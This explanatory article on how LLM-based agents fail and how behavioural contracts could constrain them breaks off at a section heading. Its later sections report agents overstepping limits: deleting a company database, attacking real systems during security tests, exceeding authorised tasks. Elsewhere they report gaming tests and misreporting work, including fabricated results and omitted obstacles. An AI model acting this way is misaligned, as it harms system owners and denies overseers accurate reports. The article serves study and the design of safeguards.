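# Failure modes of LLM-based agents and universal behavioural contracts

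## What agents, failures and contracts are

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) working in a loop. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it stops. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, companies use them for customer service, and some agents operate a web browser for a user. Their failures are common and similar enough that researchers now collect and classify them. A failure mode is a recurring way in which an agent departs from what people intended. A behavioural contract is a checkable statement of what an agent must and must not do, and under which conditions.

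Several groups of researchers, mostly working separately, want to write contracts that hold for every kind of agent. No such standard exists, so "universal behavioural contract" describes an aim. The word "contract" can also mean a bargain that agents negotiate with each other, such as the catering deals studied in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), but it does not have that meaning here.

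### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest, supplying the model's prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user types a request, say to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness combines the request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on the working directory, and sends all of it to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it returns a call to run a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of tool calls,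 until the model returns a message saying that the diagram is in place. Control then returns to the user.

The loop ends when the model produces a closing message, and nothing in the loop checks that the work is done. The model works only from the prompt, which grows with every step, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Past a threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version, and the model can't use any omitted detail unless the agent looks it up again. A trace is the full ordered record of a run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results.

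Coding agents like Codex work through a shell, a computer's command line, and mostly produce changed files, which tests can check. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes several other kinds. Customer-service agents hold a conversation while calling tools that verify an identity, look up a policy or issue a refund. Browser agents use web pages built for people. They read a page as a screenshot or as its underlying code, then click and type. Agents also work in groups, where one agent's output becomes another's input. Anthropic has built a group with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, which wrote complete applications over several hours.

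These differences make it hard to write a single rule for all of these agents. A rule such as "Do not delete what you did not create" applies to a shell command for a coding agent, a database call for a customer-service agent, and a button click for a browser agent.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the field concerned with how far people can justifiably trust a computer system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

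Suppose the harness of a flight-booking agent gives the model an empty result, with no sign of a problem, when the airline's server times out. This flaw is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as the server answers in time. When the server does time out, the model continues as if the booking had gone through. The run now depends on a reservation that does not exist, which is an error, though nobody outside the system could have noticed it yet. The failure occurs when the customer receives a message that the flight is booked and the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic uses much the same case to distinguish the trace, which ends with a message confirming the booking, from the outcome, which is the state of the database.

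The error could have stayed harmless. If the agent had looked up the reservation before replying, it would have found none and could have tried again. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system. Failures can also spread from one agent to another. If a hotel-booking agent acts on the flight agent's message, the flight agent's failure is an external fault for the hotel agent, and the chain from fault to error to failure begins again.

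Deciding where the fault lies when an agent fails is a judgement, and people can easily disagree about it. One engineer might blame the harness for passing on an empty result, while another might blame the model for treating it as success. To the user, a tool call that keeps failing looks the same whether the agent or the outside service is at fault. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, attribute the failure to the agent if it repeats the call without using the error message, and to the service if the agent sent a valid request but the service had changed or gone down.

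The specification can be at fault too. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service that follows its specification still fails if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Anthropic reports a roughly opposite case, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test, as written, because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

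### Measuring agreement between labellers

If the location of a fault is a judgement, a failure taxonomy (an organised list of failure modes with definitions) is only useful when different people apply it in the same way. The usual check is to have two people label the same traces independently and to compute Cohen's kappa. *Kappa* corrects for the fact that two labellers will sometimes agree by luck. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) gives it, the formula is

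κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the share of cases on which the labellers agreed and Pe is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative.

Suppose Ana and Ben each read 100 traces of failed runs and decide whether the agent or something outside it was responsible.

| | Ben: agent | Ben: outside | Total |
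|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: agent | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Ana: outside | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 traces, so Po is 0.80. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) describes Cohen's method of calculating chance agreement, which assumes that both labellers guess at random but keep their own proportions. Ana would choose "agent" 60% of the time and Ben 50%, so they would both choose "agent" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and "outside" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Pe is therefore 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

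The correction for chance has the largest effect when one label dominates. Suppose each labeller blames the agent in 90 of 100 traces, and the two agree on 90 traces overall. Raw agreement rises to 0.90, but chance agreement is now 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

For real failures, Li and colleagues report agreement (kappa) between 0.61 and 0.79. Their labellers worked independently on 150 failures from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs, and 80 from the research literature. On the GitHub failures, kappa was 0.71 for who was responsible and 0.65 for the exact type of failure. In an earlier pilot it was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. Good agreement does not make the labels correct, since two people can make the same mistake.

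### Design by Contract

Programmers were writing down what software requires and delivers long before there were agents. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. One of its examples is a program that divides a whole number x by another, y, through repeated subtraction. Hoare proves that the quotient q and the remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y. The proof needs no precondition, not even that y is nonzero, because P{Q}R covers only runs that finish, and when y is zero the program keeps subtracting zero forever.

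Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned this into a way of organising software, which he built into a programming language called Eiffel. His analogy is a Paris courier. The client must hand over a package of no more than five kilograms and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, and need not deal with anything too heavy or unpaid. In software the client is the code that calls a function, and the function is the supplier. A refund function for an online shop might carry this contract:

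```
refund(order, amount)
    require    amount > 0
               order.refunded + amount <= order.paid
    ensure     order.refunded = old order.refunded + amount

invariant      order.refunded <= order.paid
```

The "require" lines are the precondition. The "ensure" line is the postcondition, which must be true when the function returns ("old" marks the value on entry). For Meyer, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the function. If some other part of the shop's software requests a refund of minus ten euros, the refund function does not have to meet its postcondition.

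The invariant applies to every function that touches an order, including functions added later. Meyer requires it to hold whenever other code can observe the order, but allows a function to break it temporarily during a call. An agent's invariant has to hold throughout the run, because every tool call may affect the world. Meyer also allows a new version of a function to require less of its callers or guarantee more, but not to require more or guarantee less. The same rule would be a sensible test for replacing one agent with another.

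### What changes when the program is an agent

Hoare's paper opens with the claim that all the properties of a program follow, in principle, from its text. An agent's prompt is the nearest thing it has to a program text, but Bhardwaj (2026) points out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* that prompts are prose without formal semantics, so no fixed rule determines what they require. A compiler gives "amount > 0" exactly one meaning. By contrast, Codex's prompt includes prose instructions on when to ask the user for permission to run a command, which are open to interpretation and cannot make the model comply. Codex also confines its shell tool in a sandbox that limits access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not extend to tools from other suppliers.

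Bhardwaj calls the gap between formal software contracts and informal prompts the root cause of a whole class of agent failures, which seems too strong. The GitHub failures that Li and colleagues collected cluster around the execution of actions, tools, interfaces and infrastructure, and many of them would happen even under the most precise instructions. But the gap is real, and a contract has to close it by stating the prompt's informal requirements as tests.

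An agent may also do different things on different runs of the same task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, for which the probability of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. One clean test run is therefore weak evidence that an agent keeps to its contract, and a fault that appears once may not appear again when an engineer tries to reproduce it.

Finally, many different runs can be correct. Anthropic found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order were too brittle, because agents regularly found valid routes the test designers had not anticipated. Its advice is often to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. A contract must also exclude bad paths, without prescribing a good one. For example, an agent that wipes a customer database and then restores it from a backup ends up with the right result, but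 most database owners would still want a rule against doing so.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have a precise vocabulary for this. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, credit the distinction to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport and supply formal definitions. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops simply repeats its last state for ever) and a property P as a set of such sequences, the acceptable ones. Then:

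- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, however unpromising, has some continuation that lands in P.

"The agent never refunds more than the customer paid" is a safety property, because a breach happens at an identifiable step and recovering the money later does not undo it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because even after 500 silent steps the answer may still come at step 501. Adding a deadline, as in "Every request gets an answer within ten turns", makes it a safety property, because once the tenth turn passes without an answer, nothing later can undo the breach.

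Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is the smallest one that contains P. The other property excludes only the runs that the safety property allows and P does not, and they show that it is always a liveness property. For Hoare's division program, the safety property is that any answer it gives is correct, and the liveness property is that it finishes.

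The distinction between safety and liveness affects what a monitor, a program that reads a trace and reports breaches, can detect. A monitor can catch a broken safety property at the step where it breaks, provided the trace records the relevant facts, but it can never establish that a pure liveness property has failed while the run is still going. This limit matters less for agents than for programs meant to run indefinitely, because an agent's loop does stop, and if it stops without an answer, the monitor can report the failure. A contract made up entirely of prohibitions is also risky, because an agent can satisfy it by doing nothing. Temporal logic can express both kinds of property formally, and assume-guarantee contracts tie what an agent must do to what its surroundings must supply.

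### One description for all agents

Large programs often relied on a peculiarity of one machine, such as how it handled numbers too large to store, without the programmers noticing. To make programs portable, Hoare proposed that programmers try to prove them correct from axioms true of every machine. Where a proof failed, they could rewrite the program or state the peculiarity as a precondition. They could then move the program with confidence to any machine that met the condition.

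Failure modes and rules identified for one kind of agent may or may not apply to another. A failure mode that researchers find in coding agents may come from language models working in loops, in which case browser agents should show it too, or it may come from using a shell. A clause such as "confirm before any irreversible step" may carry over to a browser agent unchanged, or only after somebody has worked out which clicks are irreversible. The question is whether one description of failures and one set of rules against them can cover all agents, and how much users must add for each new kind of agent.

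## How single agents fail when they use tools

A single agent using tools can fail at any stage of its loop. It can misread the goal, plan badly, choose the wrong tool, misunderstand a result, lose track of what it knew, repeat a step that keeps failing, stop too early, or report a success it did not achieve. Researchers have found all of these failures in recorded runs. Groups of agents and agents that read hostile text fail in further ways.

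### Three studies of failed runs

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, analysed 900 traces by hand, after attempts to have language models do the reading produced plausible patterns that did not survive a check. The traces came from three models, each of which attempted ten office-style tasks 30 times. Names and data changed at random between runs, so that no model could succeed from memory. Each agent had 29 tools and at most 20 turns. Adding up Roig's counts gives these successes:

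| Task | Runs per model | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create files and folders | 60 | 58 | 59 | 60 |
| Copy given lines from a long text | 60 | 48 | 53 | 57 |
| Calculate from CSV files (plain-text tables) | 90 | 3 | 45 | 80 |
| Query a database | 90 | 37 | 60 | 64 |

The models get larger from left to right, but size doesn't explain the scores well. The older DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture as V3.1 but scored 59% on the full benchmark, against 92% for V3.1. Granite, about a twentieth the size of V3, scored 58.5%. Roig attributes V3.1's improvement over V3 to additional training on agent tasks. All three models shown date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so we can infer little about current models from these rates. The traces are more useful for showing how each kind of failure happens.

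In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as tasks get longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on over 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't count. Finding and buying headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions. They then lengthened the tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks together.

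As tasks got longer, success rates held up or declined gently at first and then collapsed. Web tasks collapsed after very little lengthening, while operating-system and database tasks could be lengthened further. This pattern suggests that longer tasks also make the individual steps harder. If the error rate per step were constant, success would fall fastest at the start. An agent that gets 98% of steps right, for example, would finish about 85% of eight-step tasks and 36% of fifty-step tasks.

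Wang, Bai and colleagues sort failures into seven categories, and a single run can belong to several of them:

| Category | One of their examples |
|---|---|
| Environment | The system refuses a shell command, and the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | A robot told to put a block in the mismatching bowl puts it in the matching one |
| False assumption | An agent assumes that every database table has a "created_at" column |
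| Planning error | During a migration, the agent deletes the backup before the data transfer is complete |
| Catastrophic forgetting | An agent told never to touch the payments tables later proposes deleting an index on them |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Memory limitation | Figures the agent read earlier drop out of its prompt as the history grows |

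A language model did most of the labelling. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs agreed with a kappa of 0.61, and on 40 runs the model's agreement with one human labeller was 0.84. Some boundaries between categories are blurred, and the paper also uses the robot that chooses the matching bowl as an example of a false assumption. Still, Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, and that better base models alone are unlikely to fix them.

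The third study, *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, ICML 2026), examines which abilities failing agents lacked, using about 10,000 runs by seven models on four existing benchmarks. It divides failures into those of planning and acting, monitoring progress, and judging the outcome, then maps each type to skills such as tracking the current state, correcting oneself or following a policy. Some patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families, which gives some hope that a single vocabulary could describe all agents' failures.

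### Goals, plans and tool choices

A model receives its goal as text and fills any gaps with plausible guesses. In one of Roig's database tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 had to report figures for a company that did not exist in the data. The expected answer was zero. In some runs, the model correctly found that the company was missing but then reported the figures of a company with a similar name. Roig suspects that training models to be helpful encourages such substitutions.

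The failures were partly due to the task's wording, which did not specify what to do if the company was missing. An easier version instructed the agent to check the database's structure first and to answer zero if the company was absent. Average success over eight rounds of testing was 87.5% with this version, up from 53%. Most of the remaining failures involved other missing values, which the added instructions did not cover.

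An agent can understand its goal and still fail because it plans badly. Granite 4 Small had to count the customers in a CSV file and calculate their average age. It had a tool for running Python, and a few lines of code would have been enough. In all 30 runs, it read the file into its prompt and produced the answer by predicting text, which is an unreliable way to average a long column of numbers. On a related task, it answered 305,460 when the correct total was about 920,968. Granite did much better with databases, possibly because the names of the database tools made their purpose obvious.

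The model also writes each tool call as text, including the arguments (the details it passes to the tool), so it can write a plausible file name as easily as a real one. When Granite had to analyse several CSV files, it began 28 of 30 runs by trying to open them with a database tool. Sometimes it then tried to run a program called "analyze.py", which did not exist. In the database tasks, it tried to use a table called "orders" when the real name was "enterprise_orders".

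Errors like these are fairly harmless, because the tool returns an error message and the agent can try something else. An invented argument that the tool accepts is worse. Granite sometimes guessed "SW" as the code for a region without checking which codes the database used. The query ran but matched no records, so it returned zero, which Granite reported as the answer.

Roig found that an added instruction can remedy guessed table names. On the simplest database task, telling Granite to inspect the database's structure first raised its success from 13 of 30 runs to all 30. The failure may therefore come from a missing instruction rather than a missing skill in Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' sense. The instruction is also close to a precondition that the agent must have read a table's structure before querying it. A monitor could check that from the trace.

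### Results and memory

An agent can misinterpret correct information from a tool. In another of Roig's database tasks, the agent had to find total revenue using three of six tables. The order table already listed the revenue from each order, but DeepSeek V3.1 multiplied that figure by a price from one of the irrelevant tables. This mistake caused all ten of its failures in 30 runs, and both of the other models made it too. The models seem to treat everything in the prompt as something they should use, a tendency Roig compares to Chekhov's gun, the principle that anything a playwright puts on stage must serve the plot.

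Agents can also catch their own mistakes. In the customer-age task, Llama 4 Maverick often guessed the wrong column name and got an average age of 0.0. It saw from its output that this was impossible and fixed the code. It recovered this way in 21 of its 22 successes on that task. The same check would not have exposed Granite's zero for the region "SW", because a region can have no orders.

Wang, Bai and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can lose context. The information may drop out of the prompt, as it can when Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, or it may still be in the prompt but no longer affect what the model does. They call the second problem "catastrophic forgetting", a term that usually refers to a model losing old abilities during new training.

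In one of Roig's traces, Maverick stopped using information that was still in its prompt. It had to create a set of folders at a location that the task specified in full. When its first attempt failed, it looked up the directory in which the harness was running, then treated that as the target. It was still creating folders in the wrong place when its 20 turns ran out. The correct location was in the prompt throughout, so a larger memory would not have helped. A harness could have repeated the location before each step, or compared every new folder's path with it.

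### Retrying, stopping and reporting

Granite's only failure in the easiest file task began when it left out the final closing brace of a tool call. The harness returned an invalid-request error with the advice to "escape necessary characters". Granite made 19 attempts to recover. It changed the escaping, which had been correct, and at one point switched to a different tool, but it never added the brace. The error message probably made things worse by pointing to the wrong cause. Each failed call also stayed in the prompt as another example of the faulty format.

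From traces like this one, Roig concludes that an agent's ability to recover from mistakes predicts success better than whether it gets things right the first time. This conclusion rests on only three models, so it is more an informed impression than a measurement, though it does fit the traces. DeepSeek V3.1 also made mistakes but usually diagnosed them.

An agent can also fail by wrongly concluding that a task is impossible and giving up. In four of its 11 failures on the task of finding total revenue, Granite retrieved the full description of the database, decided that a table it needed was missing and wrote "null" as the answer. The data it needed was in other tables.

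An agent's closing message is predicted text, so it need not match what happened. After several failed attempts to debug its Python code, Maverick proposed a "hypothetical example" with 100 customers and an average age of 35.5, then wrote those numbers to the answer file as its result. In another run, the task required a decimal point in the answer. Maverick read back its file, which contained 306765, and then announced that it had saved 306765.0. A user who read only the announcement would have had no reason to check the file, but a program could have compared the two numbers because both were in the trace.

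### Links that expire and tokens that must stay intact

Many online services return items that the agent has to use later. A cloud-storage service may return a download link that works for 30 seconds and contains a signature, a code calculated from the rest of the link. A login service may return a token, a string of characters that proves the holder has permission to do something. The agent has to copy such an item exactly and use it before it expires. Paraphrasing is often harmless with other tool results, but a paraphrased link or token will not work.

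Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, call this an "observation contract" and define it by four things: the item o, the time t₀ at which the service issued it, the length of time τ for which it lasts, and a test π that returns 1 for an intact copy and 0 for a damaged one. If the agent submits a copy o′ at time t′, it keeps the contract when

t₀ ≤ t′ < t₀ + τ  and  π(o′) = 1.

A run complies only if every submission passes both tests. The test π compares SHA-256 hashes, which are digital fingerprints that change if even one character changes. Submitting on time and keeping the copy intact are separate abilities, and an agent needs both.

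An agent can fail by using expiring links in the wrong order. For example, it might have three links that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, each leading to a download that takes 8 seconds. If it uses the 60-second link first and the 30-second link next, 16 seconds pass and the 10-second link expires. If it starts with the 10-second link, the downloads begin at 0, 8 and 16 seconds, and all three work. An agent can also fail when it copies a link that is too long for the tool, such as a signed link of 256 characters when the tool accepts only 200. It can succeed if the harness stores the link and lets the agent refer to it by a short name.

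CONTRACTBENCH has 33 tasks modelled on real services and run on a simulated clock. More than two-thirds of them test timing and copying together. Some also reproduce damage that ordinary software does to items in transit, such as wrapping a long token over two lines or reordering the parts of a link. It is debatable whether to blame the agent for that kind of damage, but the tasks are solvable, since a reference solution passed ten different versions of every task. The scoring program reads only the server's log, so an agent can't pass by claiming that it complied.

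Failed runs receive one of 15 labels, although two of these are "success" and "other". Four labels concern timing, including the use of an expired item, and nine concern what Wang, He and colleagues call integrity, including altered tokens and missing fields. They argue that every rule they found in the services' specifications can be reduced to a check on time, a check on exact copying, or both. Their labels fit that claim rather loosely, because the integrity group includes retrying before a waiting period is over, which is a matter of timing, and failing to undo an earlier change, which is hard to see as a copying error.

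The researchers tested 38 model variants from 15 families, running each task three times, for 99 runs per variant. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 77.8%, while Llama 3.3 70B, though not a small model, scored 7.1%. Every model scored zero on a task that required recalling information over several turns. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the version with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 0%, and the 9-billion-parameter version scored 56.6%. The smaller model could write valid tool calls but gave up after one or two failures, while the larger one waited for maintenance periods to end and tried other methods.

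The researchers also tested whether the labels could help an agent. They had GPT-5.1 retry 42 runs it had failed. It passed 6 with no hint, 8 with the correct label as a hint, and 5 with a wrong label. They present the gap of 7.1 percentage points between correct and wrong hints as evidence that the label's content matters, but that is a difference of three runs. In the single case where the agent had been sending requests too fast, it failed with the correct hint and passed with the wrong one. Their other suggestions look more promising. Harnesses could store long items outside the prompt, give expiry times in machine-readable form, and enforce waiting periods themselves.

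### Damage to real systems

A failed run does little harm in a benchmark, but an agent with access to live systems can destroy real data. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company. According to the company's founder, the trouble began when the agent had the wrong login details for what it was trying to do. It then used an access token that allowed far more than its task required. With one API call (a command sent from one program to another), it deleted the storage volume that held both the data and the backups.

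This account comes from one interested party, and the division of blame is disputed. The agent made the deletion call in response to an obstacle, when it could have stopped to ask. But people had given the token excessive powers and chosen where to store the backups before the run began. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and storing the backups elsewhere would have made it a minor problem. A rule requiring confirmation before any deletion would also have worked, if something other than the model enforced it.

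Agents have also pushed past obstacles in cybersecurity tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In each test the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

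Anthropic first said that the models seemed to attack real systems because they believed everything was part of the simulation. It later withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on what the models wrote in their reasoning. In one experiment, its researchers showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, individual tool results without the preceding run. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. In another experiment, researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

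Anthropic calls the two problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's biased reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

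The prompts also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They relied on the model having no internet access, and when it turned out to have access, no rule was left to limit it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of that incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

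### Whether newer models are safer

It would be convenient if each new model simply failed less. On CONTRACTBENCH, four successive OpenAI models scored as follows:

| Model | Successful runs out of 99 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 75% |

The newest of the four models performed best, but GPT-5.1 had nearly a third fewer successful runs than GPT-5. According to Wang, He and colleagues, GPT-5 and its two successors share a base model and differ only in their later training, so the decline must have come from that training. They suggest that it weakened habits of restraint, such as waiting before a retry or copying a string without changing it. Most of GPT-5.1's additional failures were in the integrity group. The explanation is plausible, but the scores can't show which part of the training was responsible.

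The small lead of GPT-5.2 over GPT-5 may be chance. Repeated runs of the same task usually gave the same result, so 99 runs provide much less information than 99 different tasks would. The fall to 49% is harder to attribute to chance. Although scores rose overall from GPT-4o to GPT-5, they fell on a task that rewards patience with a service's request limits, where GPT-4o averaged 0.80 and GPT-5 scored zero.

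Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, the newer model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. METR found that it broke rules or exploited loopholes in tests more than any public model METR had evaluated.

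In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back.

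Anthropic's results are also mixed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true in this case.

These measurements aren't directly comparable, but they are all reasons not to treat a higher version number as proof of safer behaviour. Under Meyer's rule, a new version of a function must guarantee at least as much as the one it replaces. For agents, the only way to check this is to rerun the old tests on the new model.

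In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main finding of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which is that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, an agent that cannot find a file it needs may work around the problem and hand over the result without mentioning the missing file. Such a report can leave the user believing that the work is complete even if every sentence in it is true.

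A contract could require the agent to report every obstacle it did not overcome, and a monitor could check that report against the failed steps in the trace.

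## How agents fail through other agents and hostile text

Much of what enters an agent's prompt comes from sources other than its user, such as other agents, web pages and strangers' emails. The harness adds all of it as text, and the model cannot reliably tell a true report from a mistaken one, or information from an instruction. An agent that would have done a task properly on its own can therefore fail because of what another agent or an attacker wrote.

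### MAST and its fourteen failure modes

The best-known list of failures in groups of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts worked through 150 traces, noted what went wrong in each and grouped their notes into failure modes, without fixing the categories beforehand. Three annotators then labelled traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They reached a kappa of 0.88, higher than Li and colleagues reported for their own categories. But annotators who have discussed the definitions together will tend to agree, so a newcomer with only the written definitions might agree with them less often.

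The result is 14 modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 1.1 Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores a constraint or requirement of the task |
| | 1.2 Disobeying the role specification | An agent takes over another agent's job |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | An agent repeats a step it has already finished |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Earlier context disappears and the agent acts without it |
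| | 1.5 Unawareness of termination conditions | An agent doesn't recognise that it should stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 Conversation reset | The dialogue starts again and loses its progress |
| | 2.2 Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when it lacks a fact |
| | 2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal |
| | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something another agent needs |
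| | 2.5 Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what a fellow agent contributed |
| | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent states one plan and carries out another |
| Task verification | 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete |
| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | No agent checks the result properly |
| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result but passes a wrong one |

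After settling the definitions, Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses for running several agents together. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents playing the chief executive, the programmer and the tester.

ChatDev's attempt at a chess program illustrates the system-design group. The task called for a game that accepts moves in standard chess notation, such as "Qd4". The agents wrote one that takes pairs of coordinates instead, which violates the specification even if the game is playable. A missing stopping rule causes a different failure. In *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of live agents, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to treat a message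 as finished.

Misalignment between agents often involves mistakes by both. In one of Cemri and colleagues' traces, a supervisor agent needed a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent withheld documentation showing that the username had to be a phone number, and the supervisor didn't ask for clarification when its logins kept failing, though either one could have saved the run.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives a hypothetical example of a failure in which nothing looks wrong. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot forwards an accurate summary to a booking agent. The summary doesn't mention a departure airport or a class of travel, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class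 ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form, the empty airport field would have stopped the booking.

Verification failures let other failures go undetected. In incomplete verification, agents leave out checks that matter. ChatDev's reviewers checked things like whether a chess program compiled, but not whether it followed the rules of chess, so it reached the user with bugs that a single game would have exposed. In incorrect verification, an agent checks the right thing but misjudges it.

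The frameworks failed 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but they ran on models such as GPT-4o and were tested on different benchmarks, so these rates are now only of historical interest. About 44% of the labelled failures were classed as system design, 32% as misalignment and 24% as verification.

### MAST applied to newer agents

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied the same labels to 310 traces from agents that used alerts, logs and measurements to find the causes of outages in a company's computer systems. The researchers scored each agent by recall, the share of the correct answers that it found.

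| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed trace | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Traces with lost history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

The weaker models failed more often, and their failures were messier because an early mistake stayed in the prompt and led to others. Kimi K2 drifted off the task in roughly a quarter of its failed runs. Typically, a tool returned a minor error, and the agent stopped investigating the outage to debug its own investigation scripts.

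Sebin and colleagues also compared failed runs with successful ones, which is more informative than counting failures alone. Step repetition appeared in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs, which makes sense because an agent has to rerun a query to see whether a service is recovering. A contract that banned repeated steps would break good runs. Incorrect verification was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. The agent would find the right signals but stop before checking them against the state of the system. Sebin and colleagues call this the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, though elsewhere they list it among the failures that a run can survive. Both may be true, but an engineer can't tell from the label alone whether a particular run will fail.

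Although these agents were working alone, the most common label for the two weaker models came from the inter-agent group. Kimi K2 showed a mismatch between reasoning and action in 92% of its failures. The group's name is somewhat misleading, because an agent working alone can also announce one step and take another.

### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

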